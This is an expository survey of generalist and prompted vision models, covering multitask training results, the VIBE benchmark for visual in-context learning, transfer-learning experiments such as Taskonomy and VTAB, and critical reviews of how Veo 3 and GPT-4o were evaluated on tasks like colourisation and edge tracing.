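Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) introduced the MultiModel in *One Model To Learn Them All*. They trained it on eight datasets at once, covering speech recognition, image classification, captioning, grammatical parsing and four kinds of translation. Small, separate sub-networks for text, images, sound and categories converted each input into a common form, and a large shared network did most of the computation. A command such as "To-English" selected the kind of output.

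DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent*, is a single transformer trained on 604 tasks. It treated every task as predicting the next token, where a token is a numbered item from a fixed vocabulary. Pieces of words used 32,000 of the numbers, while measurements such as the forces in a robot's joints were rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Gato took images as input but never learned to produce them, so it couldn't colour a photograph.

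Lu, Clark and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer, *Unified-IO*, on 95 datasets for tasks including image generation, object detection and answering questions about text. To let the transformer output pictures as tokens, a separate network compressed each picture into 256 tokens, each chosen from 16,384 possibilities. The vocabulary also had 1,000 tokens for positions, so four of them could describe a box around an object.

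But compression limits accuracy. For maps that show which way each surface faces, even the correct answer, once compressed and restored, would score only 59.8 on one dataset. On a related test, Unified-IO scored 44.3 and a specialist model scored 50.5. Lu and colleagues thought a better compressor could raise Unified-IO's score considerably.

Painter (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Images Speak in Images*) produced every answer as an ordinary image. For indoor distances, it mapped 0 to 10 metres onto brightness values from 0 to 255, so a wall 4 metres away had a brightness of 4 × 255/10 = 102. To label 150 kinds of object plus background, it wrote each class number as three base-6 digits and multiplied each digit by 42 to get the red, green and blue values. Class 100 is 244 in base 6, so its colour was (84, 168, 168).

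Each of Painter's training examples showed two input pictures beside their answers, with 75% of the answers hidden, and Painter learned to fill in the hidden parts. After training, a user could specify a task by supplying one picture with its answer and a new picture with the answer left blank.

In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) trained the Large Vision Model, a transformer with 3 billion weights, on 1.64 billion pictures and no text. They arranged the pictures in rows of up to 16, which they called visual sentences. A row might hold eight grey photographs, each followed by its colour version. Each picture became 256 tokens, so a full row had 4,096, and the model learned to predict the next token.

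A user prompts the model to colour a photograph by giving it a few grey-and-colour pairs followed by a new grey picture. But the training data included pairs for colourisation and style transfer, so success at either would not show that the model could perform a new task.

### Joint and separate training

Only some of these projects trained the same design both ways, and the table gives results from two of them. The first four rows come from Kaiser and colleagues and the last three from Saharia and colleagues, who trained one version of Palette on three of their four tasks. Lower FID is better.

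| Task | Measure | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Accuracy (%) | 67 | 66 |
| English-to-German translation | Tokens correct (%) | 71 | 72 |
| Speech recognition | Tokens correct (%) | 23 | 41 |
| Grammatical parsing | Sentences fully correct (%) | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| JPEG repair | FID | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Inpainting | FID | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Colourisation | FID | 3.4 | 3.7 |

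In the MultiModel, performance changed little on tasks with plenty of data and improved most on tasks with less. Parsing improved slightly, to 12.7%, even when the only other task was ImageNet classification. Kaiser and colleagues suggested that such different tasks may still share some basic computations.

The comparison gave joint training an advantage, though. Two layers of the MultiModel each contained many small sub-networks, and each input used four of them. The joint version had 240 sub-networks in each of these layers, while each separate version had 60, so some of the improvement may have come from extra capacity. The joint model was also far behind the best specialists. Its top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system.

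Palette's test was probably biased against the joint network, which had the same total number of training steps as each specialist and so must have been trained less on each task. Saharia and colleagues expected it to improve with more training. They report in their abstract that it did as well as the specialists or better, but the scores support this only for JPEG repair. It did slightly worse on the other tasks, though it replaced three specialist networks.

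*TMT* (2024) made a similar comparison for six kinds of translation between speech, images and text, such as describing a picture aloud. Every model trained for 300,000 steps. The joint model did better on every task except generating images from text, where the difference was slight.

Results for the other generalist models are harder to interpret, because their developers mainly compared them with systems of different designs. Unified-IO averaged 64.3 on a benchmark of seven vision tasks, twice the runner-up's 32.0. But the runner-up could perform only four of the tasks and scored zero on the rest. On the four it could perform, Unified-IO averaged 70.3 and the runner-up 56.0, a clear but much smaller lead.

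Painter set a record for estimating distance on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, and was competitive with specialist models on its other tasks. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the Large Vision Model performed worse than specialist models. They also trained it on different parts of their data and found that still images, video and labelled pictures each improved its predictions on four vision tasks. Each part was smaller than the full dataset, so this result can't fully separate the benefit of variety from that of more data.

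### Which tasks helped and which interfered

An average can hide tasks that hurt one another. To find them, Lu and colleagues removed one group of tasks at a time from Unified-IO's training. They also shortened each run so that the remaining tasks had about as many examples as before. Some of the scores were:

| Tasks removed | Naming objects | Answering questions about pictures | Locating body joints |
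|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| Image generation | 52.7 | 64.2 | 18.3 |
| Captioning | 49.7 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Text-only tasks | 56.1 | 65.9 | 69.3 |

Most changes were small, which is encouraging for joint training on such a varied mixture of tasks. The largest gain came from removing the text-only tasks, which raised the score for naming objects by almost six points. Classifying sentences may have interfered with classifying pictures. Captioning may have hurt question answering because writing free text takes up more of the network's capacity than giving short answers.

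The strangest result is the collapse in locating joints. When trained without image generation, the network often placed the joints of a standing person on people in other postures. Learning to generate images, and perhaps to fill in missing parts, seems to have helped it use the image it was given. Lu and colleagues ran these tests on their second-largest network and warned that the largest might behave differently.

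"A Generalist Agent", the paper that introduced Gato, found that unrelated training data could help, hurt or have no effect. It compared versions of the network that were trained on different data and then fine-tuned on a new task. Training first on only text and ordinary images helped with a navigation game whose graphics look fairly natural. It didn't help with balancing a pole on a cart, and it made the network worse at a simulated assembly task. Neither of the last two tasks uses images, so the network could reuse little of what it had learned.

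Gato's average performance also rose with size, from 79 million to 364 million to 1.18 billion weights, with the same amount of training data. Larger networks may have enough capacity to keep tasks from interfering with each other, but they usually do better on single tasks too, so this trend alone doesn't show that size reduces interference.

### Can a model infer a task from one example?

Given an example pair of pictures, Painter and the Large Vision Model might infer what changed between the two and make the same change to a new picture, or they might match the pair to one of their training tasks and perform that task as they learned it. The results look the same either way on tasks from their training.

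Alexei Efros, who worked on pix2pix, CycleGAN and the Large Vision Model, described a similar problem in his 2017 Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, *Self-Supervised Visual Learning and Synthesis*. Software had captioned one photograph "a car parked by the side of the road". The caption was correct, but it would also have suited most car photographs in an image search, so it was weak evidence of what the software had recognised.

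Unified-IO showed signs of this problem with written instructions. It scored 78.9 at finding a described object when the question was worded as in training, but 41.5 when the question was simply where the object was. Removing the spaces around the punctuation in that second question cut the score to 0.1.

In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the two possibilities with a benchmark called VIBE. Each model receives one example pair and a new picture. The benchmark covers 106 combinations of 12 tasks and 14 datasets. Many of the pictures are unlike ordinary photographs, including retinal scans, brain scans, underwater scenes, paintings and thermal images.

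The tasks fall into three groups:

- Five involve finding or measuring something: outlining regions by class, tracing edges, estimating distance, locating body joints and detecting objects.
- Four involve repair: inpainting, removing noise, colourisation and removing effects such as rain or haze.
- Three involve other changes: converting one kind of image to another, rotating or flipping a picture, and removing an object.

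Halady and colleagues compared six models with a baseline that ignores the new picture and returns the example's answer unchanged. They tested Painter, the Large Vision Model and its smaller relative DeLVM. They also tested MAE-VQGAN, which had learned to fill in missing parts of figures from computer vision papers. The other two, PromptDiffusion and SD-VICL, both used the image generator Stable Diffusion, but SD-VICL did not train it further. Instead, it changed the generator's attention so that each part of the new picture could draw on matching parts of the example.

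Distance estimation gives the clearest picture of the failures. The numbers are errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Indoor scenes | Underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the example's answer | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| SD-VICL | 1.48 | 2.28 |
| MAE-VQGAN | 1.75 | 2.16 |
| Painter | 2.70 | 3.58 |
| Large Vision Model | 2.73 | 4.34 |
| PromptDiffusion | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| DeLVM | 3.10 | 2.87 |

The indoor scenes come from NYUv2, on which Painter had once set the record. Painter's own tests used the brightness code it had learned for distance. VIBE used a different colour code, shown in the example, but most of the models produced either distances in another code or a different kind of map. Painter's poor score therefore doesn't mean it had lost its ability to estimate distance. SD-VICL and MAE-VQGAN matched the example's colours but got the distances wrong.

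Only SD-VICL and MAE-VQGAN beat the baseline at outlining regions by class, and only SD-VICL did so on every dataset. The other four had the same problem as before, keeping the class colours from their training even though the example showed different ones.

On colourisation, DeLVM and Painter, which had never been trained on this task, returned the grey photograph unchanged. The Large Vision Model and SD-VICL added sensible colours but lost fine detail when they compressed the picture, so automatic scores could rank them below a model that had added no colour.

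Painter also made a mistake when it was used to remove noise from medical scans and underwater pictures. It brightened these dark images, as it had learned to do in another training task.

Results were better for detecting objects, where Painter, the Large Vision Model and SD-VICL all beat the baseline. SD-VICL also traced cracks in surfaces with a score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect and copying gets 0.04. But no model could rotate a picture by 90 degrees, and only MAE-VQGAN had much success at flipping one. Averaged over all the tasks, SD-VICL ranked first, followed by the Large Vision Model, Painter, MAE-VQGAN and DeLVM. PromptDiffusion ranked below the baseline, although it ran without the text prompts it can also use.

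Halady and colleagues concluded that most of these models learn to use the example only to select a task from training, which they then perform as they were trained to. They attributed this to the training data, which always presented a few tasks in the same arrangement. A model could do well on such data by recognising the type of task, without matching parts of the new picture to parts of the example. MAE-VQGAN's training figures were too varied for this shortcut to work, and SD-VICL's altered attention matches the parts directly.

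This explanation fits Painter's errors well, but the benchmark can't prove it, because the six models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The benchmark was also stricter than some of the developers' own tests. Bai and colleagues usually gave the Large Vision Model at least five example pairs or seven pictures in sequence, and the model did better with longer prompts.

A single pair can also be ambiguous. In one VIBE example, the pair shows a wolf in a snowy forest, first in grey and then in colour, and the new picture is a grey bison in a forest. SD-VICL's colours suited the snowy pair, while the Large Vision Model's were closer to the original photograph and scored higher. Either result could be a reasonable reading of the pair.

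All six are openly available research models, and none is among the strongest of 2026. The MultiModel, Gato, Unified-IO, Painter and the Large Vision Model are now mostly of historical interest. Newer work starts from much larger image and video generators that take written instructions, such as Veo 3 and Vision Banana, which Gabeur and colleagues built from Nano Banana Pro. VIBE included neither. Its best performer was still a general image generator with no training on example pairs, and it outranked four models trained to use such pairs and another model built on the same generator.

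## Experiments on what training for one task does for another

Most of the models in VIBE could not work out a new task from one example pair. They might still learn it quickly with further training, and that would be transfer, the second level of generality. Style transfer reused a recognition network, and AV-HuBERT's training on sound helped it read lips in silent video, but these are single cases. Other researchers have measured how far transfer extends and where it fails.

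### How researchers measure transfer

A transfer experiment starts with a network pretrained on a source task and a smaller set of labelled examples for a target task. The researcher can freeze the network's weights and train only a small readout, often a single layer, that turns the network's internal numbers into answers. This tests whether the network already holds the useful information in a form that a small readout can use. The researcher can instead fine-tune all the weights, which usually scores higher but makes it harder to tell what the network had learned beforehand. In both cases, the researcher needs to compare the result with a baseline of the same architecture trained from random weights on the same target data.

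Pretraining can show a large benefit or none, depending on how much target data the researcher uses. Suppose a network trained from scratch needs 10,000 labelled photographs to name 80% of birds correctly, and a pretrained one needs 2,000, a saving of 8,000 labels. With 2,000 labels each, the network trained from scratch might score 60%, so the gain from pretraining is 20 points. With 100,000 labels each, both might score 92%, so the gain is zero.

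The saving also doesn't count any labels used in pretraining. If pretraining used ImageNet's 1.28 million labels, it would take 160 tasks like this one to save that many. In practice, someone else has usually already done the pretraining and put the weights online.

### Which layers transfer

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured transfer one layer at a time. They divided ImageNet's thousand categories into two random halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top and trained those on B. If the resulting network was as accurate as one trained only on B, the copied layers were general, at least for these two tasks.

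The first two layers transferred almost perfectly, since simple features such as edges are useful for almost any photograph. Accuracy fell more noticeably from the fourth layer on, partly because later layers were specialised for A. But accuracy also dropped when Yosinski and colleagues froze layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B, even though the task was the same. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and the retrained layers couldn't recover that fit. The lost fit caused most of the drop at layers three to five, and specialisation caused most of it at layers six and seven.

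Transfer was worse between less similar tasks. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for the random halves and 25 when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Copied layers still beat random ones, which performed close to chance from the third layer on.

When the copied layers could keep learning, the network did slightly better than one trained only on task B, by 1.6 points on average. Longer training doesn't explain this, because a control network trained for just as long on B alone showed no gain. But both tasks were ImageNet classification, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks with a different kind of output.

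### One recognition network on many tasks

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tried a wider range of tasks. They froze OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet, and took 4,096 numbers from a late layer for each picture. They trained a linear classifier on these numbers for the classification tasks, and compared the numbers directly to find pictures of the same object. The scores below are percentages, though the exact measure varies by task.

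| Task | Best method without a deep network | Frozen network | Frozen network with extra processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in everyday photographs | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Finding the same Oxford building | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| Finding the same sculpture | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |

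The extra processing consisted of generic steps, such as adding cropped and rotated copies of the pictures. The frozen network did worse than the hand-built methods on scenes, birds and flowers without these steps, but had the best results on all the classification tasks once they were added. It did so even though many of the other methods had been built for one task and some used additional labels, such as the positions of a bird's parts.

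The ImageNet-trained network still did worse than competing methods at finding particular sculptures and Oxford buildings. ImageNet training teaches a network to give every church the same label, which prepares it poorly for telling one church from another.

SeRC, a Swedish research centre, calls the paper a turning point that persuaded prominent researchers to adopt deep learning for image analysis. However, SeRC was involved in the work, and AlexNet had already started the shift two years earlier.

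### A map of transfer between 26 tasks

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) compared tasks with very different outputs, including estimating distance, tracing edges, classifying scenes and colourisation. They collected about 4 million indoor pictures from some 600 buildings, each labelled for every task. All the networks learned from the same pictures, so differences in transfer had to come from the tasks. Colourisation served only as a source task, so the researchers tested how training on it affected other tasks but not the reverse.

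They built their map in four steps:

1. They trained one network from scratch for each task, using 120,000 pictures.
2. They froze each network's encoder, the part that turns a picture into internal numbers, and trained small readouts for the other tasks on up to 16,000 pictures. Some readouts combined several encoders. In all they trained about 3,000 readouts, which took 47,886 hours of processor time.
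3. They converted the results to a common scale, since an error in distance can't be compared directly with an error in edges.
4. A program chose which tasks to train in full, within a fixed budget, and which of these each remaining task should draw on.

In the third step, they counted how often one source beat another on the same target. Suppose source 1 beats source 2 on 75% of test pictures. It wins three times as often as it loses, which gives the matrix [[1, 3], [1/3, 1]]. Multiplying this matrix by the list (3, 1) gives (6, 2), which is the same list doubled, so (3, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. Scaling it to add up to one gives the sources scores of 0.75 and 0.25. With 25 sources, the same calculation turns hundreds of pairwise results into one score per source.

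Zamir and colleagues reported that they could solve ten tasks with about two thirds fewer labels than training each one separately would need, with nearly the same performance. This could work if, for example, two tasks got 120,000 labels each and the other eight got 16,000 each. The total would be 368,000 labels, 69% fewer than the 1.2 million needed to give all ten tasks 120,000.

The saving is available only to someone who already has the map. Making the map required labels for all 26 tasks, although the researchers computed many of them from 3D scans of the buildings and took others from existing networks.

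Networks trained to predict the direction a surface faces transferred better to predicting distance than the reverse, even though surface direction can be calculated from distances. Going through an intermediate task almost never helped.

The map's ranking of sources also matched results on other photographs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 on ImageNet and 0.86 on Places, a collection of scenes. Both tests, however, used categories likely to occur indoors. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) later estimated such relationships with less computation by comparing the networks' internal representations, without training any readouts.

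### Colourisation as pretraining

To colour a school bus yellow, a network has to respond differently to buses and vans, so colourisation might teach it to recognise objects without labels. Larsson and colleagues tried this briefly in their 2016 paper, and Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich (2017) tested it in detail in *Colorization as a Proxy Task for Visual Understanding*. They trained VGG-16 to colour 3.7 million unlabelled photographs, then trained it to outline 20 kinds of object. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, using grey photographs.

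| Pretraining | Readout only (%) | All weights fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 35.1 |
| Colourisation, 3.7 million unlabelled photographs | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet, 100,000 labelled photographs | not reported | 57.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.3 million labelled photographs | 60.8 | 66.5 |

Colourisation gave about two thirds of the benefit of full ImageNet pretraining. Its 3.7 million unlabelled examples helped about as much as roughly 100,000 labelled ones. The colouriser fell much further behind the ImageNet network when its weights were frozen, because many of its internal features were specific to colour and fine-tuning had to repurpose them. It also gained nothing from colour photographs, while the ImageNet network gained three points.

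The choice of loss also affected transfer. Predicting probabilities for many hues and strengths of colour led to a score of 52.9, compared with 48.0 for predicting a single colour. The number of possible answers may be part of the reason. When Larsson and colleagues merged ImageNet's thousand categories into two, with the same photographs, the score after pretraining fell from 62.0 to 46.1.

To use colour as an input as well, Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, divided a network into halves. One half predicted colour from brightness and the other predicted brightness from colour, and the researchers then joined the two sets of internal numbers. They froze the result and trained a linear readout to classify ImageNet photographs. With the best layer of each network, accuracy was:

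| Pretraining | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 17.1 |
| Reproducing the whole input | 20.1 |
| Colourisation | 33.1 |
| Solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs | 34.7 |
| Split-brain | 35.4 |
| ImageNet labels | 50.5 |

The network in the last row had an advantage because it had already trained on the task being tested, so the comparison among the other rows is fairer. Predicting a missing part of the picture taught the network far more than copying the whole picture, and colourisation was close to the best methods of its time.

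### Matching human judgements of similarity

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested how well recognition networks could judge which of two pictures looks more like a third, a task none of them had been trained for. They collected 484,000 human judgements. In most, a person saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original.

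To get a network's answer, they compared its activations for the patches, which is the idea behind LPIPS:

d = Σₗ average over positions of ‖ yₗ − y′ₗ ‖²

Here yₗ and y′ₗ are the activations of the original and the distorted patch at layer l, scaled to unit length at each position. The network's choice is the version with the smaller d.

People don't always agree, which limits the possible score. If four people in five prefer one version, two answers picked at random match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Averaged over the tests, human answers scored 73.9%. Squared pixel error scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while three recognition networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. The best of them closed about half the gap between the older measures and people.

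Self-supervised networks did about as well as those trained on labels, but networks with random weights did little better than the older measures. In style transfer, by contrast, random weights sometimes gave results as good as trained ones.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that "a good feature is a good feature", whatever the task, but their results support a weaker claim. Across networks, the similarity score correlated at 0.64 with performance at classifying objects, but only at 0.36 with performance at detecting them.

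The researchers also trained the network directly on the human judgements. Adjusting only the importance of each channel usually helped a little. Fine-tuning the whole network improved its performance on the kinds of distortion in the training data but reduced it on the output of real image-processing programs, so the extra training on a narrow set of examples made the network less general.

### When training from scratch catches up

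By 2018, most researchers building object detectors started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) asked whether this improved the final result or only saved time. They trained detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects per photograph, and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding the objects and placing accurate boxes around them.

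| COCO training photographs | From scratch | ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Pretraining made no difference to the detector's final score, even when its training set was cut to 10,000 photographs. Earlier comparisons had stopped training too soon. On a typical short schedule, the detector trained from scratch scored 36.8 and the pretrained one 40.3, but the difference disappeared with three times as much training. Even then, the detector trained from scratch had processed fewer photographs than the other had during pretraining and fine-tuning combined.

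When data was limited, He and colleagues chose training settings to suit the pretrained detector, so the comparison was, if anything, biased against training from scratch. With 1,000 photographs, better settings raised the score of the detector trained from scratch to 5.4, still well below the pretrained detector's score.

The threshold of about 10,000 photographs doesn't apply everywhere. On PASCAL VOC, which has about 15,000 training photographs but fewer labelled objects in each, models still scored 82.7 with pretraining and 77.6 without it. The type of task may matter too. ImageNet labels give an object's category but not its location, and pretraining helped least on measures that required precise positions. This may be why Yosinski and colleagues found a small lasting benefit on a large dataset and He and colleagues found none.

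### Weak and negative transfer

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) tested networks on 19 tasks, with only 1,000 labels for each. The benchmark, VTAB, has seven tasks with ordinary photographs, four with satellite or medical images, and eight about the structure of a scene, such as counting objects or estimating distance. The main experiments used networks of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet's photographs.

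Average accuracy was 42.1% for models trained from scratch and 65.6% for models pretrained on labels, which fell to 57.3% when the pretrained weights were frozen. The best purely self-supervised method, predicting how far a photograph had been rotated, reached 59.6%. Combining rotation prediction with labels reached 67.5%.

Some of this benefit came from a weak baseline. After a much more thorough search for good training settings, the networks trained from scratch averaged 59.2% and those pretrained on labels 71.2%. The gap had fallen from 23.5 points to 12. The results for individual tasks, using the better settings, varied widely:

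| Task | 1,000 labels: from scratch | 1,000 labels: pretrained | All labels: from scratch | All labels: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cat and dog | 48.0 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Land use in satellite images | 91.5 | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 73.4 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | 77.0 | 80.2 | 91.2 | 87.3 |
| Camera elevation | 79.1 | 57.8 | 94.0 | 98.5 |

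Pretraining nearly doubled accuracy on images of cats and dogs, many of which resemble ImageNet's categories. It helped modestly on satellite images and eye disease with 1,000 labels, and hardly at all with the full datasets.

The last two rows show negative transfer, where pretraining made the result worse than starting from scratch. With 1,000 labels, pretraining lowered the score for estimating the camera's elevation by 21 points. Zhai and colleagues suggested that training on ImageNet labels makes networks discard information that such tasks need. A good classifier has to recognize a chair from any angle, so it discards the angle. With all the labels, the network could relearn it. For cancer detection, by contrast, pretraining helped slightly with 1,000 labels but lowered the score by four points with the full dataset.

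In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) also found that ImageNet pretraining offered little benefit on two large medical imaging tasks, and that small, simple networks could do about as well as the standard large ones. They attributed some of the effects of pretraining to the large size of the standard networks and the scale of their starting weights, rather than to reused knowledge of photographs. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) adds that ImageNet features are a particularly poor match for grey-scale scans.

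These differences mean that an average score depends heavily on which tasks it includes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ran 32 models on VTAB and found that their ranking changed depending on which groups of tasks were counted.

### Which pretraining transfers best now

In 2019, pretraining on ImageNet labels was still hard to beat. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, two other kinds of pretraining lead. One is self-supervision, used by DINOv3, which learns from images alone, mainly by giving matching outputs for different views of the same photograph. The other is used by SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, which learns mainly by matching pictures with their captions. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) explains that SigLIP 2 also includes some self-supervision, so the two kinds overlap.

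DINOv3 does best when the location of things matters. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) tested how well encoders spot defective products after one example of each product. DINOv3 ranked a defective item as more suspicious than a sound one 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the original SigLIP, 79.0% for CLIP and 73.1% for an older convolutional network.

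Outdoor scenes gave a similar result. In the *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026), a DINOv3 network with 840 million weights scored 74.7% at labelling regions of a picture, while a network with 3 billion weights and supervised pretraining scored 66.1%, though the two also differ in architecture. Among encoders of equal size, self-supervised methods and those that predict hidden parts of an image scored highest, followed by image–text pretraining and then a method that predicts an image piece by piece, with 4.7 points between the highest and lowest scores. The report attributes this whole gap to pretraining, but published encoders usually differ in their pretraining data as well as their method.

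Encoders with image–text pretraining do best at supplying a language model with information about pictures. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP 2 had the nine highest average scores across 11 tests, which included answering questions about photographs and reading documents. This makes sense because SigLIP 2 has already learned to relate pictures to words.

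The best encoder in 2026 is DINOv3 for finding and outlining things and SigLIP 2 for describing them. The ranking can change with the rest of the system, even within one application. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) tested four frozen encoders in robot-control models and found that the best encoder for a small model was not reliably the best for a larger one.

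Image generators may become a third option for pretraining. In 2019, Zhai and colleagues found that generative models were the weakest form of pretraining overall, and some were worse than no pretraining. Vision Banana's results suggest that this is changing.

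## Tests of prompted image and video models on tasks they were not built for

Transfer learning still requires training for each new task, while prompting only requires the user to describe the task. A single prompted model could therefore replace many specialist models without anyone collecting training examples. From 2025, several groups tested how well prompted image and video generators could do tasks they were not built for.

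### Veo 3 on 62 tasks

In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's video generator Veo 3, which turned each starting picture and instruction into an eight-second video. For example, they tested whether it could find the edges in a photograph by asking it to turn every edge into a black outline and make the objects fade away. They generated 18,384 videos, including those from tests of the previous version, Veo 2. They used 744 of these for a broad survey of 62 tasks and the rest to measure seven tasks in more detail.

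For each task in the survey, they generated twelve videos, usually from one picture, and judged for themselves how many had succeeded.

| Task | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Removing blur | 12 |
| Filling in missing parts of a picture | 12 |
| Tracing edges | 11 |
| Style transfer | 9 |
| Sharpening a low-resolution picture | 9 |
| Outlining each object | 4 |
| Guiding a mouse through a maze | 2 |
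| Colourisation | 1 |

The style-transfer test asked for a picture of a macaw in the manner of the Austrian painter Hundertwasser. Veo 3 succeeded 75% of the time at this and 8% of the time at colourisation, but twelve attempts give only a rough estimate. If p is the share of successes in n attempts, a standard 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

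This gives ranges of about 47% to 91% for style transfer and 1.5% to 35% for colourisation. The ranges don't overlap, so Veo 3 really was better at restyling its one picture than at colouring the other. But they only account for chance variation between repeated attempts at the same picture. A different photograph or instruction might have changed either result by much more.

Veo 3's failure at colourisation may be partly due to the instruction, "Perform colorization on this image", which gave only the technical name of the task and didn't describe what the video should show. But the instruction for sharpening was just as brief, and Veo 3 succeeded in nine of twelve attempts.

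### Best attempts and typical attempts

Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1 at tracing edges in 50 test photographs, compared with 0.90 for the best specialist model. Some of its apparent errors were real edges, in foliage and tyre treads, that the people who labelled the photographs hadn't traced.

Veo 3's edge-detection score of 0.77 is for the best of ten videos per photograph, which Wiedemer and colleagues chose by comparing all ten with the right answer. Someone who wanted an edge map would not have the right answer and would have to choose a video some other way, so they should expect a lower score.

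When a model gets ten attempts at a task and only one has to succeed, even random guessing can score well. In one task, Veo 3 had to take the animals out of a scene and line them up on a white background, and the video counted as a success if the number of animals was right. There were between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, and the chance that at least one of ten guesses is right is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%. Veo 3 scored 93% with ten attempts, which is well above chance, but by less than it first appears. Veo 2 did about as well as guessing.

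Veo 3, which Google announced only five months after Veo 2, improved most on the reasoning tasks. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, up from 14% for Veo 2. It still did poorly on other tasks. When asked for a depth map, it did little more than separate the foreground from the background. In puzzles where it had to rotate or reflect an object in the same way as an example, it did worse than chance because it tended to use the wrong axis. Taking a majority vote over more attempts lowered its score on these puzzles further.

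Wiedemer and colleagues predicted that once video models became cheap and reliable enough, they would probably replace most specialist vision models. They wrote in their abstract that video models "are" on a path to becoming general-purpose vision models. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they changed "are" to "may be".

### The prompt rewriter and the effect of wording

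Google's service has a language model rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to Veo 3, and that language model may sometimes solve the problem itself. Wiedemer and colleagues thought this probably explained Veo 3's success at small Sudoku puzzles. They treated the rewriter and the video generator as one system, but they also gave the pictures from three other tasks to a language model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task. This is good evidence that Veo 3's success on those three came from the video generator, but it leaves the question open for most of the other tasks.

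Small changes in wording had large effects. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 half of a symmetrical pattern on a grid and tried ten prompts asking for the other half. Depending on the prompt, the success rate ranged from 8% to 48% for recognisable shapes, such as letters, and from 4% to 68% for random patterns. The most successful prompt asked Veo 3 to reflect the pattern instantly along the central vertical axis without changing the existing half. Less successful ones described an artist at work or asked for a smooth animation, which may have led the model to keep adding movement.

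Wiedemer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on Veo 3's abilities, since a better instruction might always exist. This is a fair claim about what the model can do, but they chose their instructions with care, so someone trying a task for the first time could easily get worse results.

### GPT-4o and black-and-white photographs

Two studies from 2025 tested GPT-4o on colourisation. One, *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), compared it with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and with CtrlColor, a specialist colouriser. OpenAI did not yet offer a way to run the model automatically, so the researchers judged a few examples by eye. They marked all three systems as successful.

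Chen and colleagues describe the pictures less favourably. GPT-4o's colours were more natural than Gemini's but rather dark. GPT-4o also didn't make a cat white when instructed to, and it changed the shape of a person's face. They thought CtrlColor's results were the best overall.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation*, asked GPT-4o for the same kinds of photograph in five colour schemes, such as "Classic Warm" and "Modern Cool", and called the results "highly convincing". They found that the model put warm tones on skin and wood, and that colours didn't bleed from one object into another. They chose their prompts by hand to show what the model could do, and they gave no scores.

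Together, these studies make it likely that GPT-4o could colour a photograph believably in 2025, but they can't establish how often it would succeed or whether it matched the specialists.

GPT-4o can alter a face when it colours a photograph because it generates the whole picture again. Most specialist colourisers can't make this kind of error because they keep the photograph's original lightness. In an archive, it would be a more serious error than giving a coat the wrong colour.

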